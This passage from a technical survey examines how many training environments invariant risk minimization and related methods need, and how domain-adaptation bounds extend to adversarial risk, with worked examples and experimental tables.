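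Suppose that the learner combines the spurious features into one number, $p^\top v$. Given the label, this number has mean $y\,p^\top\mu_j$ and variance $\|p\|^2\sigma_j^2$, so the best weight for it in environment $j$ is $2p^\top\mu_j / (\|p\|^2\sigma_j^2)$. The combination satisfies IRM's constraint if this weight is the same in every environment, which means that for some constant $c$,

$$p^\top \mu_j = c\,\sigma_j^2 \quad \text{for } j = 1, \dots, k.$$

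For an informative combination, $c$ is not zero and affects only the length of $p$, so we can set it to 1. That leaves $k$ linear equations in the $s$ coordinates of $p$. If $k \le s$ and the means are linearly independent, a solution always exists. Because $p^\top v$ carries information about the label, adding it to $u$ lowers the training loss, so IRM's optimum relies on $p^\top v$. If $k > s$, there are more equations than unknowns and usually no solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore conclude that IRM recovers the optimal invariant predictor exactly when $k > s$.

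### A case with two spurious features

Suppose there is one invariant feature $u$, whose mean is the label $y$, and two spurious features $v_1$ and $v_2$. All three have variance 1 in every environment, and both labels are equally common. For the label $+1$, the means of $(v_1, v_2)$ are $(2, 1)$ in environment A and $(1, 2)$ in environment B.

Neither spurious feature passes on its own. The best weight for $v_1$ is 4 in A and 2 in B, and for $v_2$ it is the reverse. But their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 3 in both. IRM therefore accepts the sum and combines it with $u$, which gives the following errors:

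| Classifier | Error in A and B | Error if A's spurious means change sign |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ only | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| $u$ and $v_1 + v_2$ | 1.0% | 93.2% |

In environment C, with means $(2, 2)$, the best weight for the sum is 4, so adding C means the sum no longer passes. No other combination passes either, because with equal variances a combination passes only if all the environments' means lie on a common line, and the means of A, B and C form a triangle. With $s$ spurious features, the means must instead lie on a common flat surface of dimension $s - 1$. Such a surface can always pass through $s$ points, but it can pass through $s + 1$ only if they are specially placed.

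When the spurious variances differ, $s + 1$ environments may not be enough, because a feature can also mix $u$ and $v$. Suppose there is a single spurious feature, with mean 2 and variance 1 in one environment and mean 3 and variance 3 in another. The combination $3u + v$ has mean 5 and variance 10 in the first and mean 6 and variance 12 in the second, so its best weight is 1 in both. Its errors are 5.7% and 4.2%, compared with 15.9% for $u$ alone, so IRM would select this combination, which relies on the spurious feature, even though there are $k = s + 1 = 2$ environments. The theorem excludes this case with a condition on the variances. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe that condition as almost always satisfied, but it is never satisfied with exactly $s + 1$ environments. With one more environment, the result generally holds again.

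In their experiment, with three invariant and six spurious features, IRM did about as badly as ERM under reversed correlations until the number of environments reached the threshold. With more than six environments, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. But training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned the penalty and learning rate carefully.

### Methods that need fewer environments

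*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gives two methods that find the spurious directions directly instead of through the best classifier.

ISR-Mean averages the inputs with label $+1$ in each environment. These averages differ between environments only in spurious directions, so the method discards every direction in which they vary and trains a classifier on the rest. Since $k$ environments give at most $k - 1$ independent differences, ISR-Mean also needs $s + 1$ environments. But it does not use the variances, so the combination $3u + v$ does not make it fail, and it avoids IRM's difficult optimization.

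ISR-Cov compares covariance matrices and needs only two environments, however many spurious features there are. In the case with two spurious features, suppose each has variance 1 in environment A and 2 in environment B. The covariance matrices of $(u, v_1, v_2)$ within a class are then $\mathrm{diag}(1,1,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,2,2)$. Their difference, $\mathrm{diag}(0,1,1)$, identifies both spurious features. The method also assumes that the spurious variances differ between the two environments. With the original variances, all equal to 1, the difference is zero and the method can't distinguish the spurious features from the invariant one.

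Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) shows that with $c$ classes, about $s/c + 1$ environments are enough, because each class has its own averages to compare. This requires the averages of different classes to shift in different directions. In the binary model above, the two classes' averages are mirror images, so the second class doesn't reduce the number of environments needed.

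*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of environments needed to order $\log s$, for $s$ spurious dimensions, by assuming that each environment's spurious covariance matrix includes a random perturbation. The algorithm divides the environments into small groups. In the first group, it finds the largest set of directions whose covariances within each class match across environments, and discards the others. It then repeats this on the remaining directions with a new group. A spurious direction that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, and each round removes at least half of the remaining spurious dimensions with high probability. A thousand spurious dimensions therefore take about ten rounds, although the number of environments per round includes further logarithmic factors.

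Chen and colleagues prove that IRM still fails in this model when $k \le s$. They also show that two environments are enough in principle, because subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from the other's identifies the whole spurious subspace, as in ISR-Cov. They consider that method too brittle to use outside the model. The logarithmic count is therefore a requirement of their algorithm rather than of the problem itself.

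| Method | Environments needed | With $s = 100$ | What must vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, equal variances | $s + 1$ | 101 | Spurious means, in every direction |
| ISR-Mean | $s + 1$ | 101 | Spurious means, in every direction |
| ISR with 10 classes | about $s/10 + 1$ | 11 | Spurious means, differently for each class |
| Iterative feature matching | order $\log s$ | about 7 rounds | Spurious covariances, at random |
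| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | Spurious variances |

The alternatives to IRM also assume that the invariant features of each class have the same distribution in every environment, which is a stronger assumption than a stable relationship with the label. In the regression example, the variance of $X_1$ rises from 10 to 20 while its coefficient stays at 1, so a method that compared variances would discard $X_1$.

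Wang and colleagues also applied their methods to the features of trained neural networks. Each of the three datasets pairs a label with a misleading attribute, such as waterbirds with water backgrounds, and each value of the attribute is an environment. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of label and attribute. GroupDRO, which focuses on the worst training group, retrains the whole network.

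| Dataset | ERM | ERM, then ISR-Mean | ERM, then ISR-Cov | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

With two environments, ISR-Mean can use only one difference in means, which may be why ISR-Cov did better. The training data includes every combination of label and attribute, so the experiment does not test whether the methods work in new environments.

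### Different environments, not just more of them

If environment C had means $(0, 3)$ instead of $(2, 2)$, it would lie on the same line as A and B and rule out nothing. The same is true of $(100, -97)$, even though it is very far from both. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) cites a result that a few training domains can be enough if the shift between them is large. In the linear-Gaussian model, the direction of the shift matters as well as its size.

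Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this with the matrix

$$F = \sum_{i < j} (\mu_i - \mu_j)(\mu_i - \mu_j)^\top.$$

Its smallest eigenvalue is zero if the environments leave some spurious direction unchanged. For A and B the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Adding C at $(2, 2)$ raises them to 3 and 1, even though the largest difference in any single feature is still 1.

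The thresholds above assume unlimited examples, whereas *Against All Likelihood* (2026) describes the practical problem as "doubly underspecified", with few environments and limited data from each. In a version of the model where the shifts cover every direction, Zhou and colleagues find that the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

$$\frac{r s}{k\,\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far apart the environments are. Doubling that separation cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement for each one but leaves the total unchanged.

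In a simulation in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026), two identical environments with 50 examples each were less useful than three with 25 each, where the third reversed every spurious relationship. *SplitJEPA* (2026) gives a practical case in which variation alone is not enough. If a robot's viewpoint and lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two never changes, and the learner cannot tell that combination from a stable feature.

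Other conditions concern how the environments differ rather than how many there are. When environments differ by disturbances added to the inputs, *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) requires some weighted average of the disturbances to be stronger in every direction than their simple average. The paper shows that this condition is nearly necessary and gives an example with three environments and three inputs where the stable rule cannot be identified.

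More environments can also remove useful information. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that each added domain can only shrink the set of features that are stable across all domains. A feature that works in nine of ten training hospitals is lost, even if the next hospital resembles those nine.

Even when two environments contain enough information to identify the stable features, finding them may take too long. Gu and colleagues study linear regression on variables that the learner observes directly. The stable variables are identifiable if every set that includes a misleading variable has different regression coefficients in at least two environments. Two environments can satisfy this condition for any number of variables. But deciding whether some set of variables has the same nonzero coefficients in both is NP-hard,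 so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Trying every subset of 30 variables would take more than a billion regressions. ISR-Cov avoids this search because its assumptions allow it to find the stable features from a single matrix. Zhou and colleagues prove a related hardness result for two environments, which depends on an unproved assumption about a different statistical problem.

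### What happens with nonlinear features?

The equation count relies on linear representations. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each environment would also remove one degree of freedom in the nonlinear case, but could not prove it. They reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments. One experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour is the only spurious feature in that data, so even the linear count requires only two environments.

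Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that the hoped-for argument fails by constructing a nonlinear representation that outputs only the invariant features near the training data and all the features everywhere else. For example, with 1,000 spurious features, each with variance 1, "near" can mean inside a ball of squared radius 1,500 around each class's spurious mean in each training environment. A training example's squared distance from its own mean averages 1,000, and the chance that it falls outside the ball is less than one in $10^{13}$. On the training data, this representation is therefore practically indistinguishable from the invariant one, and its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero.

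Suppose a new environment's means differ from every training mean by one standard deviation in each spurious feature. The average squared distance from an input to a training mean is then at least 2,000, so nearly every input falls outside the balls and the classifier behaves like ERM. Its error can exceed 97% if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough. Adding environments helps only if their balls cover the places where new environments might lie, and in that case ERM would probably do well too.

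This proves that IRM's penalty does not rule out such a classifier, but it does not prove that training would find it. Restricting the class of representations might exclude the classifier, but the guarantee would then depend on that restriction as well as on the number of environments.

Later work adds assumptions of this kind. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) was an early attempt to go beyond the linear theorem. Gu and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of their identification condition to nonlinear relationships, but it applies to variables the learner observes directly, not to features it must infer from pixels. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) extends another linear guarantee to nonlinear models by assuming "sufficient and diverse training domains", a condition the paper calls impractical. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), the bound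 for a new environment includes that environment's distance from the closest training environment, so the guarantee again weakens for targets unlike the training data.

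## What changes when the target error is adversarial risk?

The bounds so far measure error on inputs exactly as the target domain produces them. Adversarial risk also counts the mistakes that an attacker could cause by altering those inputs. Let $B(x)$ be the set of versions of $x$ that an attacker may submit, including $x$ itself. For a labelling rule $f$ without randomness, the adversarial risk of $h$ on domain $D$, also called its robust error, is

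$$\tilde\varepsilon_D(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\bigl[h(x') \ne f(x)\ \text{for some } x' \in B(x)\bigr].$$

In image experiments, $B(x)$ usually contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a fixed amount $r$, such as 8/255 of the brightness range.

### Which label does an altered input have?

The formula compares the prediction on the altered input $x'$ with the label of the original $x$. This suits spam filtering, because writing "inv0ice" does not turn a fraudulent message into a genuine one. Comparing $h(x')$ with $f(x')$ instead makes sense if an alteration can change the correct label, as when someone edits a photograph of a cat until it shows a dog. Deng, Mahdavi and colleagues (2023) use both ideas in *On the Hardness of Robustness Transfer*. They keep the original label in the risk they want to bound, but when they compare two hypotheses, they evaluate both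 on the altered input.

The choice of label for altered inputs matters even in a simple case. Suppose inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the correct label is 1 when $x \ge 0.5$, and an attacker can move any input by up to 0.05. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 labels every unaltered input correctly, but the attacker can push inputs between 0.45 and 0.5 over the cut-off and inputs between 0.5 and 0.55 under it. The adversarial risk is therefore 0.1 if altered inputs keep their original labels, but 0 if they take the labels of their new positions.

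With the original labels, no classifier has adversarial risk below 0.1. For any $x$ between 0.4 and 0.5, the inputs $x$ and $x + 0.1$ have different labels, and the attacker can move both to $x + 0.05$. Whatever the classifier predicts there, it is wrong for one of the two. These pairs cover 20% of all inputs, so the classifier is wrong on at least 10% of all inputs.

The joint error λ is then no longer 0, even when source and target are the same domain and $H$ contains the correct rule. It is 0.1 if λ is the ordinary source error plus the robust target error, and 0.2 if λ uses robust error in both domains. Four recent bounds handle this unavoidable error in different ways.

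### Altered inputs as the target domain

The most direct approach treats the original inputs as the source domain and the altered ones as the target. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, apply the 2010 bound to this pair. If $D'$ is the distribution of inputs after the attack, then

$$\tilde\varepsilon_D(h) \le \varepsilon_D(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(D, D') + \lambda.$$

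They treat λ as a constant and train a network to reduce the other two terms.

In the threshold example, $\lambda$ is the only nonzero term. If the attacker moves every input between 0.45 and 0.5 up by 0.05, and every input between 0.5 and 0.55 down by 0.05, the two groups swap places. The altered inputs are therefore still uniform, so the divergence is 0, and the ordinary error is also 0. But the altered inputs in these two strips have reversed labels, so for any cut-off, the errors on the original and altered inputs sum to at least 0.1. So $\lambda = 0.1$, and the bound equals the true adversarial risk.

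Bashivan and colleagues assume that one labelling rule covers both domains. In the example, this assumption would make λ zero and the bound wrong. Their training method also contradicts the assumption, because it keeps each input's original label. λ is not constant during training either, because the attack depends on the classifier, so the altered domain changes as the classifier does.

The learner creates the altered inputs from labelled ones, so it has target labels, which is an advantage over ordinary domain adaptation. Bashivan and colleagues use these labels to train the domain classifier to compare original and altered inputs within each class. In the example, this would reveal the swap, because 10% of inputs with label 0 lie between 0.45 and 0.5 before the attack and none do afterwards.

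They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with $r$ of about 8/255. The table gives accuracy against two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and AutoAttack combines four attacks. Adversarial training means training on attacked images, and TRADES penalizes a network for changing its prediction when an image is altered.

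| Method | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| Feature desensitization | 86.0% | 59.4% | 37.3% |

The new method did best against PGD, the kind of attack used in training, but TRADES did better against AutoAttack. Bashivan and colleagues argue that adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound on adversarial risk, because the training attack can miss the worst alteration, and that their method minimizes an upper bound. But their method creates the altered domain with the same kind of attack, so the bound covers only the alterations that this attack finds. The 22-point difference between the PGD and AutoAttack results suggests that the attack misses many alterations.

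The estimated divergence still tracked the gap between robust and ordinary error, with both rising as the attack grew stronger. A domain classifier trained only on PGD also predicted the gap well for other attacks.

### The worst altered target

Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, consider a target that differs from the source even before the attack. The learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Let $\tilde T$ range over every sample that the attacker could make from the target sample, with each input keeping its original label. For $n$ examples from each domain, their bound is

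$$\tilde\varepsilon_T(h) \le \hat\varepsilon_S(h) + \sup_{\tilde T}\bigl[\hat d_{H\Delta H}(S, \tilde T) + 2\hat\lambda(S, \tilde T)\bigr] + O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\max\{d, \tilde d\}\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The number $\tilde d$ is the adversarial VC dimension, which measures how many patterns of robust success and failure $H$ can produce.

Suppose the source and target both have the uniform distribution from the threshold example. Swapping the two strips around 0.5 makes $\hat\lambda$ about 0.1. The attacker can also push nearby inputs on both sides into the interval $[0.2, 0.3]$, which doubles the interval's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and raises the divergence to 0.2. The bound for the cut-off 0.5 is then $0.2 + 2 \times 0.1 = 0.4$, four times the true risk. Applying the 2010 bound directly to the worst altered target would halve both terms and give 0.2.

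To get a training objective, Wang and colleagues replace $\hat\lambda$ with the classifier's own errors on the source and the altered target. The resulting bound is true but useless as a certificate, because its right-hand side includes twice the robust target error on the sample, which is essentially the quantity it is supposed to bound. It is more useful as a training objective that combines a source loss, an alignment term for the altered target, and a loss on altered target inputs with pseudo-labels.

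They compared this method with others on 46 source-target pairs from four image benchmarks, with $r = 2/255$. The table gives average target accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Method | Digits | Office-Home | PACS | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial network, no defence | 53.4% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the source | 61.7% | 29.9% | 47.0% | 28.5% |
| TRADES on the pseudo-labelled target | 69.4% | 40.6% | 71.1% | 69.1% |
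| DART, unaltered source | 74.4% | 39.6% | 72.6% | 71.3% |

Much of the improvement over source-only training comes from pseudo-labels, since the third method uses them more simply and gets close to DART on three of the benchmarks. All the methods used a small labelled target sample for tuning, which a learner in this setting would not normally have.

Removing the alignment term from DART lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 7, 22 and 3 points on three source-target pairs. Removing the pseudo-label loss lowered it by 17, 13 and 19 points, a larger drop on two of the three pairs. The pseudo-label loss stands in for λ, which domain-adversarial training ignores.

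### Putting the attack into the divergence

Yang, Lee and Kim (2025), in *TAROT*, start from the disparity discrepancy, which fixes the trained classifier $h$ and searches for only one other hypothesis. Let $\tilde\varepsilon_T(h, h')$ be the probability that the attacker can make the prediction of $h$ on the altered input differ from that of $h'$ on the original. For classification error, their bound becomes

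$$\tilde\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \sup_{h' \in H}\bigl[\tilde\varepsilon_T(h, h') - \varepsilon_S(h, h')\bigr] + \lambda.$$

The source error and λ are the ordinary ones, so only the middle term involves an attack. In the threshold example, the source error and λ are both 0. Taking $h' = h$ in the middle term gives 0.1, and no other cut-off gives more, so the bound is exact. The middle term is 0.1 even though source and target are identical, so a large value could mean either that the domains differ or that the classifier is easy to attack.

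The full theorem uses the margin loss, which also penalizes correct predictions with a narrow lead. When Yang and colleagues replace the true distributions with samples, the bound gains Rademacher terms and one more term,

$$\frac{2rL}{\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the margin and $L$ is a local Lipschitz constant, the most that the classifier's scores can change per unit of alteration near a target input. More data does not reduce this term. With $r = 16/255$ and $\theta = 1$, it alone exceeds 1 unless $L$ is below about 8.

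Yang and colleagues use the Lipschitz term to explain why it helps to start from an adversarially trained network, which tends to have a lower $L$. In their experiments, accuracy under strong attacks dropped sharply when they started from an ordinary network.

They also give a simple justification for pseudo-labels. For any teacher $g$,

$$\tilde\varepsilon_T(h) \le \tilde\varepsilon_T(h, g) + \varepsilon_T(g).$$

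If the teacher mislabels 10% of unaltered target inputs and an attacker can make $h$ contradict the teacher on 15%, the robust error of $h$ is at most 25%. Measuring the teacher's error requires target labels, but the learner can reduce the disagreement under attack without them. The strongest baseline in the TAROT experiments does this with a fixed teacher and the same robust starting network as TAROT. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack.

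| Benchmark | $r$ | Pseudo-labels only | TAROT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 16/255 | 83.0% | 83.3% |
| Office-Home | 16/255 | 44.4% | 46.8% |
| VisDA | 8/255 | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| DomainNet | 4/255 | 19.6% | 22.2% |

TAROT's biggest gain was on the source domain, which is not surprising because it trains on labelled source data. With artistic images as the source and photographs as the target, robust accuracy on the source was 64.2% for TAROT and 19.4% for the baseline. On Office-Home domains that neither method had seen, TAROT's average advantage across six comparisons was only 1.6 points.

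### Why might robustness be harder to transfer?

Deng and colleagues use robust error on both domains. Let $a_D(h, g)$ be the probability that some altered version of an input makes $h$ and $g$ disagree with each other. Their adversarial discrepancy is

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{disc}}(D_S, D_T) = \max_{h, h' \in H} |a_S(h, h') - a_T(h, h')|.$$

The 2010 proof then works almost unchanged. If an altered target input makes $h$ wrong, any other hypothesis $g$ is either wrong there too or disagrees with $h$. Moving that disagreement to the source costs at most the discrepancy. If $h$ and $g$ disagree on an altered source input, at least one of them contradicts the original label. Together, these steps give

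$$\tilde\varepsilon_T(h) \le \tilde\varepsilon_S(h) + \widetilde{\mathrm{disc}}(D_S, D_T) + \min_{g \in H}\bigl[\tilde\varepsilon_S(g) + \tilde\varepsilon_T(g)\bigr].$$

In the threshold example, this is $0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3$. Deng and colleagues prove a version that replaces the last term with a sum of three robust errors, each equal to 0.1 in the example. The next table compares the four published bounds for the cut-off 0.5, without their sampling terms. The true adversarial risk is 0.1.

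| Bound | Source error | Divergence term | Joint-error term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bashivan and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Yang and colleagues, classification error | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Deng and colleagues | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

An attack does not always increase the discrepancy. Two cut-offs disagree on an interval, and an attacker who can move inputs by 0.05 widens that interval by 0.05 on each side. The result is still an interval, so for cut-offs the adversarial discrepancy is never larger than the ordinary one, and robustness transfers as well as accuracy does. In the earlier example with 100 alternating cells, the discrepancy stays at 0.02 under attack, and the correct cut-off has a robust error of 0.1 in both domains.

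Deng and colleagues look for the extra difficulty in the sampling terms, which depend on the Rademacher complexity of pairs of hypotheses under attack. They study linear functions of $N$ inputs whose weights have $\ell_p$ norm at most $W$. The attack can raise this complexity by at most the order of

$$W^2\sqrt{\frac{N\ln n}{n}}\;\cdot\; rN^{1-1/p}\bigl(rN^{1-1/p} + M\bigr),$$

where $M$ is the largest size of an input in the matching norm. For $p = 1$, the factor $N^{1-1/p}$ is 1. For $p = 2$ and images with 784 pixels it is 28, so an attack of 8/255 enters the formula as 0.88. This favours an $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights, and such a penalty did reduce the loss of robust accuracy when they moved a linear digit classifier to new domains.

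They describe the adversarial complexity as always greater than the ordinary one, but for $p \le 2$ the theorem shows only that it is at least as large. For $p > 2$, the extra term in their lower bound is negative, so the theorem does not guarantee even that. The complexity affects only terms that shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. If robustness still failed to transfer with unlimited data from both domains, the cause would have to be the discrepancy or the joint error, which the theorem does not compare with their ordinary versions.

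The experimental results are also mixed. Deng and colleagues trained networks on each of five digit datasets, cut to 7,438 images each, and tested them on the other four. The table shows how much accuracy changed between domains for three pairs after adversarial training with $r = 8/255$.

| Training and test digits | Change in ordinary accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, then handwritten on coloured backgrounds | −49.5 points | −66.4 points |
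| Synthetic, then house numbers | −31.5 points | −66.9 points |
| House numbers, then synthetic | +2.7 points | +17.6 points |

In 13 of the 20 source-target pairs, the change in robust accuracy from source to target was worse than the change in ordinary accuracy. The seven exceptions include all four pairs with house numbers as the source. Robust accuracy was only 42.6% on house numbers and was higher on three of the four other datasets. Whether robustness transfers worse than accuracy therefore depends partly on how hard the two domains are to defend.

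### Does robust training improve ordinary accuracy elsewhere?

Deng and colleagues also bound ordinary target error by robust source error plus a remainder, for linear classifiers and domains that share a labelling rule. A stronger attack makes the remainder smaller, which they offer as a reason adversarially trained networks sometimes do better on new domains. But a stronger attack also raises the robust source error, so the bound may not fall. In their digit experiments, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on the new domain in ten of the 20 domain pairs and reduced it in the other ten.

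*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier's adversarial robustness can be unrelated to how well it transfers to a new domain. Suppose all real inputs from both domains lie on a thin surface inside a larger space, but an attacker can move them slightly off it. Changing the classifier's predictions off the surface changes its robustness without affecting its ordinary error in either domain. Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of adversarial training for transfer to regularization, which restricts the functions a network can learn. Their main results allow fine-tuning on the target, so they don't directly apply to domain generalization.

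### Robust error on random domains

None of these four bounds depends on the number of training domains, $k$. No published bound on adversarial risk seems to include $k$ explicitly, although a search could easily miss one because the literature is scattered. The derivation below uses the earlier results for random domains to fill part of this gap, but it is not a published theorem.

For a finite class, the required number of domains does not change, because a hypothesis's robust errors on the training domains are independent numbers between 0 and 1, just as its ordinary errors are. With 1,000 hypotheses and 95% confidence, 530 domains still bring the gap in average error down to 0.1. If some hypothesis passes on every domain, 100 domains are still enough to find one that passes on at least 90% of new domains. But passing on every domain is harder with robust error. If every domain is like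 the threshold example, no classifier has a robust error below 0.1, so the acceptable error $\tau$ must be at least 0.1 for any hypothesis to pass.

The argument also depends on the learner being able to find the worst alteration of each input. An attack that misses some of these alterations underestimates robust error on every domain, and adding domains does not correct this.

Infinite classes cause a more serious problem, because the VC dimension of $H$ limits the patterns of ordinary mistakes but not the patterns of robust mistakes. Suppose there are $N$ genuine messages, and an attacker can add any code of $N$ binary digits to a message. $H$ contains one filter for each code. The filter for code $s$ blocks message $i$ if the message carries code $s$ and the $i$-th digit of $s$ is 1, and it lets everything else through.

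No two filters block the same altered message, so $H$ cannot shatter two inputs and $d = 1$. But under attack, the filter for $s$ fails on message $i$ exactly when the $i$-th digit of $s$ is 1. The filters therefore produce all $2^N$ patterns of robust success and failure on the $N$ messages. Combining such examples for every $N$ gives a class with $d = 1$ and an infinite adversarial VC dimension. The bound of Wang and colleagues does not apply to this class.

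Estimates of robust error can then be badly wrong. With a million equally likely messages and a sample of 10,000, some filter has no robust errors on the sample but fails on every message outside it, so its true robust error is at least 99%. The same can happen across domains. If each message is its own domain, no filter makes errors without an attack, and the domain shattering dimension is 0. When robust errors are counted instead, the dimension is infinite, and min-max ERM can return a filter that passes on every training domain but fails on nearly all new ones.

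Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove that for some attacks and some classes of finite VC dimension, no method that must choose a member of $H$ can learn robustly, including ERM with robust error. Earlier guarantees had relied on error estimates being accurate for every hypothesis at once, as *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains. But if the learner may output a classifier outside $H$, a finite VC dimension is always enough. The method of Montasser and colleagues sometimes needs a number of examples that is exponential in $d$. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduces this to linear in $d$ with bagging, which combines classifiers trained on random subsamples.

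These results concern a single distribution, but they also imply a guarantee for random domains. If the learner takes one labelled example from each of $k$ random domains, the examples are $k$ independent draws from the average of all domains. A classifier's robust error on that average distribution equals its average robust error over new domains, so any guarantee for $k$ examples from one distribution is also a guarantee for $k$ domains. The guarantee covers only the average, so a classifier could still have high robust error on some domains. The quantile bound of Eastwood and colleagues makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it could also use robust errors in place of ordinary ones, but the learner would again need accurate estimates for each domain.

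The filters also complicate the advice of Gouk and colleagues to prefer simpler classes for new domains, because VC dimension is not a reliable measure of simplicity under adversarial attack.

### Experiments on unseen domains

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several domains and attacked them on a domain left out of training. The table gives results for networks trained with TRADES, with $r = 2/255$. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. The last row uses tissue images from four hospitals for training and from a fifth for testing.

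| Benchmark | Ordinary, training domains | Ordinary, new domain | Robust, training domains | Robust, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 91.2% | 72.3% | 79.9% | 58.0% |
| Office-Home | 69.1% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 35.8% |
| VLCS | 78.6% | 69.4% | 63.0% | 52.8% |
| TerraIncognita | 69.8% | 25.3% | 58.6% | 5.5% |
| Hospitals | 93.6% | 90.5% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

On the first three benchmarks, robust accuracy fell by about as many points as ordinary accuracy. On the hospital images, ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points and robust accuracy by 18. Someone who tested this classifier at the new hospital without an attack would see almost no sign of the drop in robust accuracy.

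Networks with higher robust accuracy on the training domains generally also had higher robust accuracy on the new domain. But robust training reduced ordinary accuracy on new domains. On PACS, ordinary accuracy was 80.2% with standard training and 72.3% with TRADES.

Alhamoud and colleagues also measured certified robustness using randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over random noise and guarantees that no alteration within a certain radius changes the result. On PACS, the average guaranteed radius for pixel changes fell by about 6% on new domains. The drop at the new hospital was about four times as large. Visual similarity between domains did not predict these changes. Photographs were the least similar to their training domains by a standard measure, yet for some alterations, such as shifting the image, the average radius was larger on photographs than on the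 training domains. A distance between unlabelled images can therefore predict poorly whether robustness will transfer, as it can for accuracy.

The number of training domains was fixed in each of these comparisons, so they do not show how robust error changes with $k$.

### Attack types as environments

A classifier trained to resist one kind of attack often fails against another. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) treats each type of attack as a domain and applies risk extrapolation, a domain generalization method that encourages similar error on every training domain. Against a combination of attacks, accuracy rose from 3.4% for the best earlier method to 25.9% on handwritten digits, and from 16.9% to 23.5% on CIFAR-10. The method also did better than earlier ones against families of attacks not used in training.

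The bounds for random domains offer little support for claims about adversarial risk, even with many attack types, because a real attacker does not draw an attack from a meta-distribution. The setting with adversarially chosen domains is closer, but an attacker can also try several attacks on the same input. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of inputs, the error is 30% on the worse of the two domains and on any mixture of them. But if the attacks succeed on sets of inputs with no input in common, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60%. Min-max training over attack types controls the error on the worse domain but not the error against an attacker who tries both. Ibrahim and colleagues report accuracy against combined attacks, and even with their method the model still misclassifies most inputs.

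## Do the bounds describe what trained models do?

A bound can be correct and still be of little practical use. Suppose five networks have errors of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% on a new domain. Bounds of 110%, 115%, 120%, 125% and 130% rank the networks correctly but don't limit the size of their errors, which can't exceed 100% anyway. Bounds within ten points of the true errors could still rank the networks incorrectly. Neither closeness to the true error nor correct ranking shows that a bound predicts how adding a training domain would change the error, and the evidence for each of these three properties differs.

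### Measuring divergence and joint error

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, trained about 12,000 image classifiers with ERM on three benchmarks. In RotatedMNIST, each domain contains handwritten digits rotated by a particular angle. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each set of training domains, they tried 100 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and other settings. They estimated the divergence between training and test domains from each network's features, and used target labels to estimate the joint error λ.

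When the bounds were loose, it was because the divergence was large. λ was small, so one classifier on the features could usually do well on both source and target. The failures in the sliding example and target B had the opposite pattern, with a small divergence and λ close to 1.

A large divergence need not cause errors. If every target image is darker than every source image, a domain classifier can separate them perfectly by brightness, but a label classifier that ignores brightness is unaffected. Vedantam and colleagues conclude that low divergence seems neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance on a new domain.

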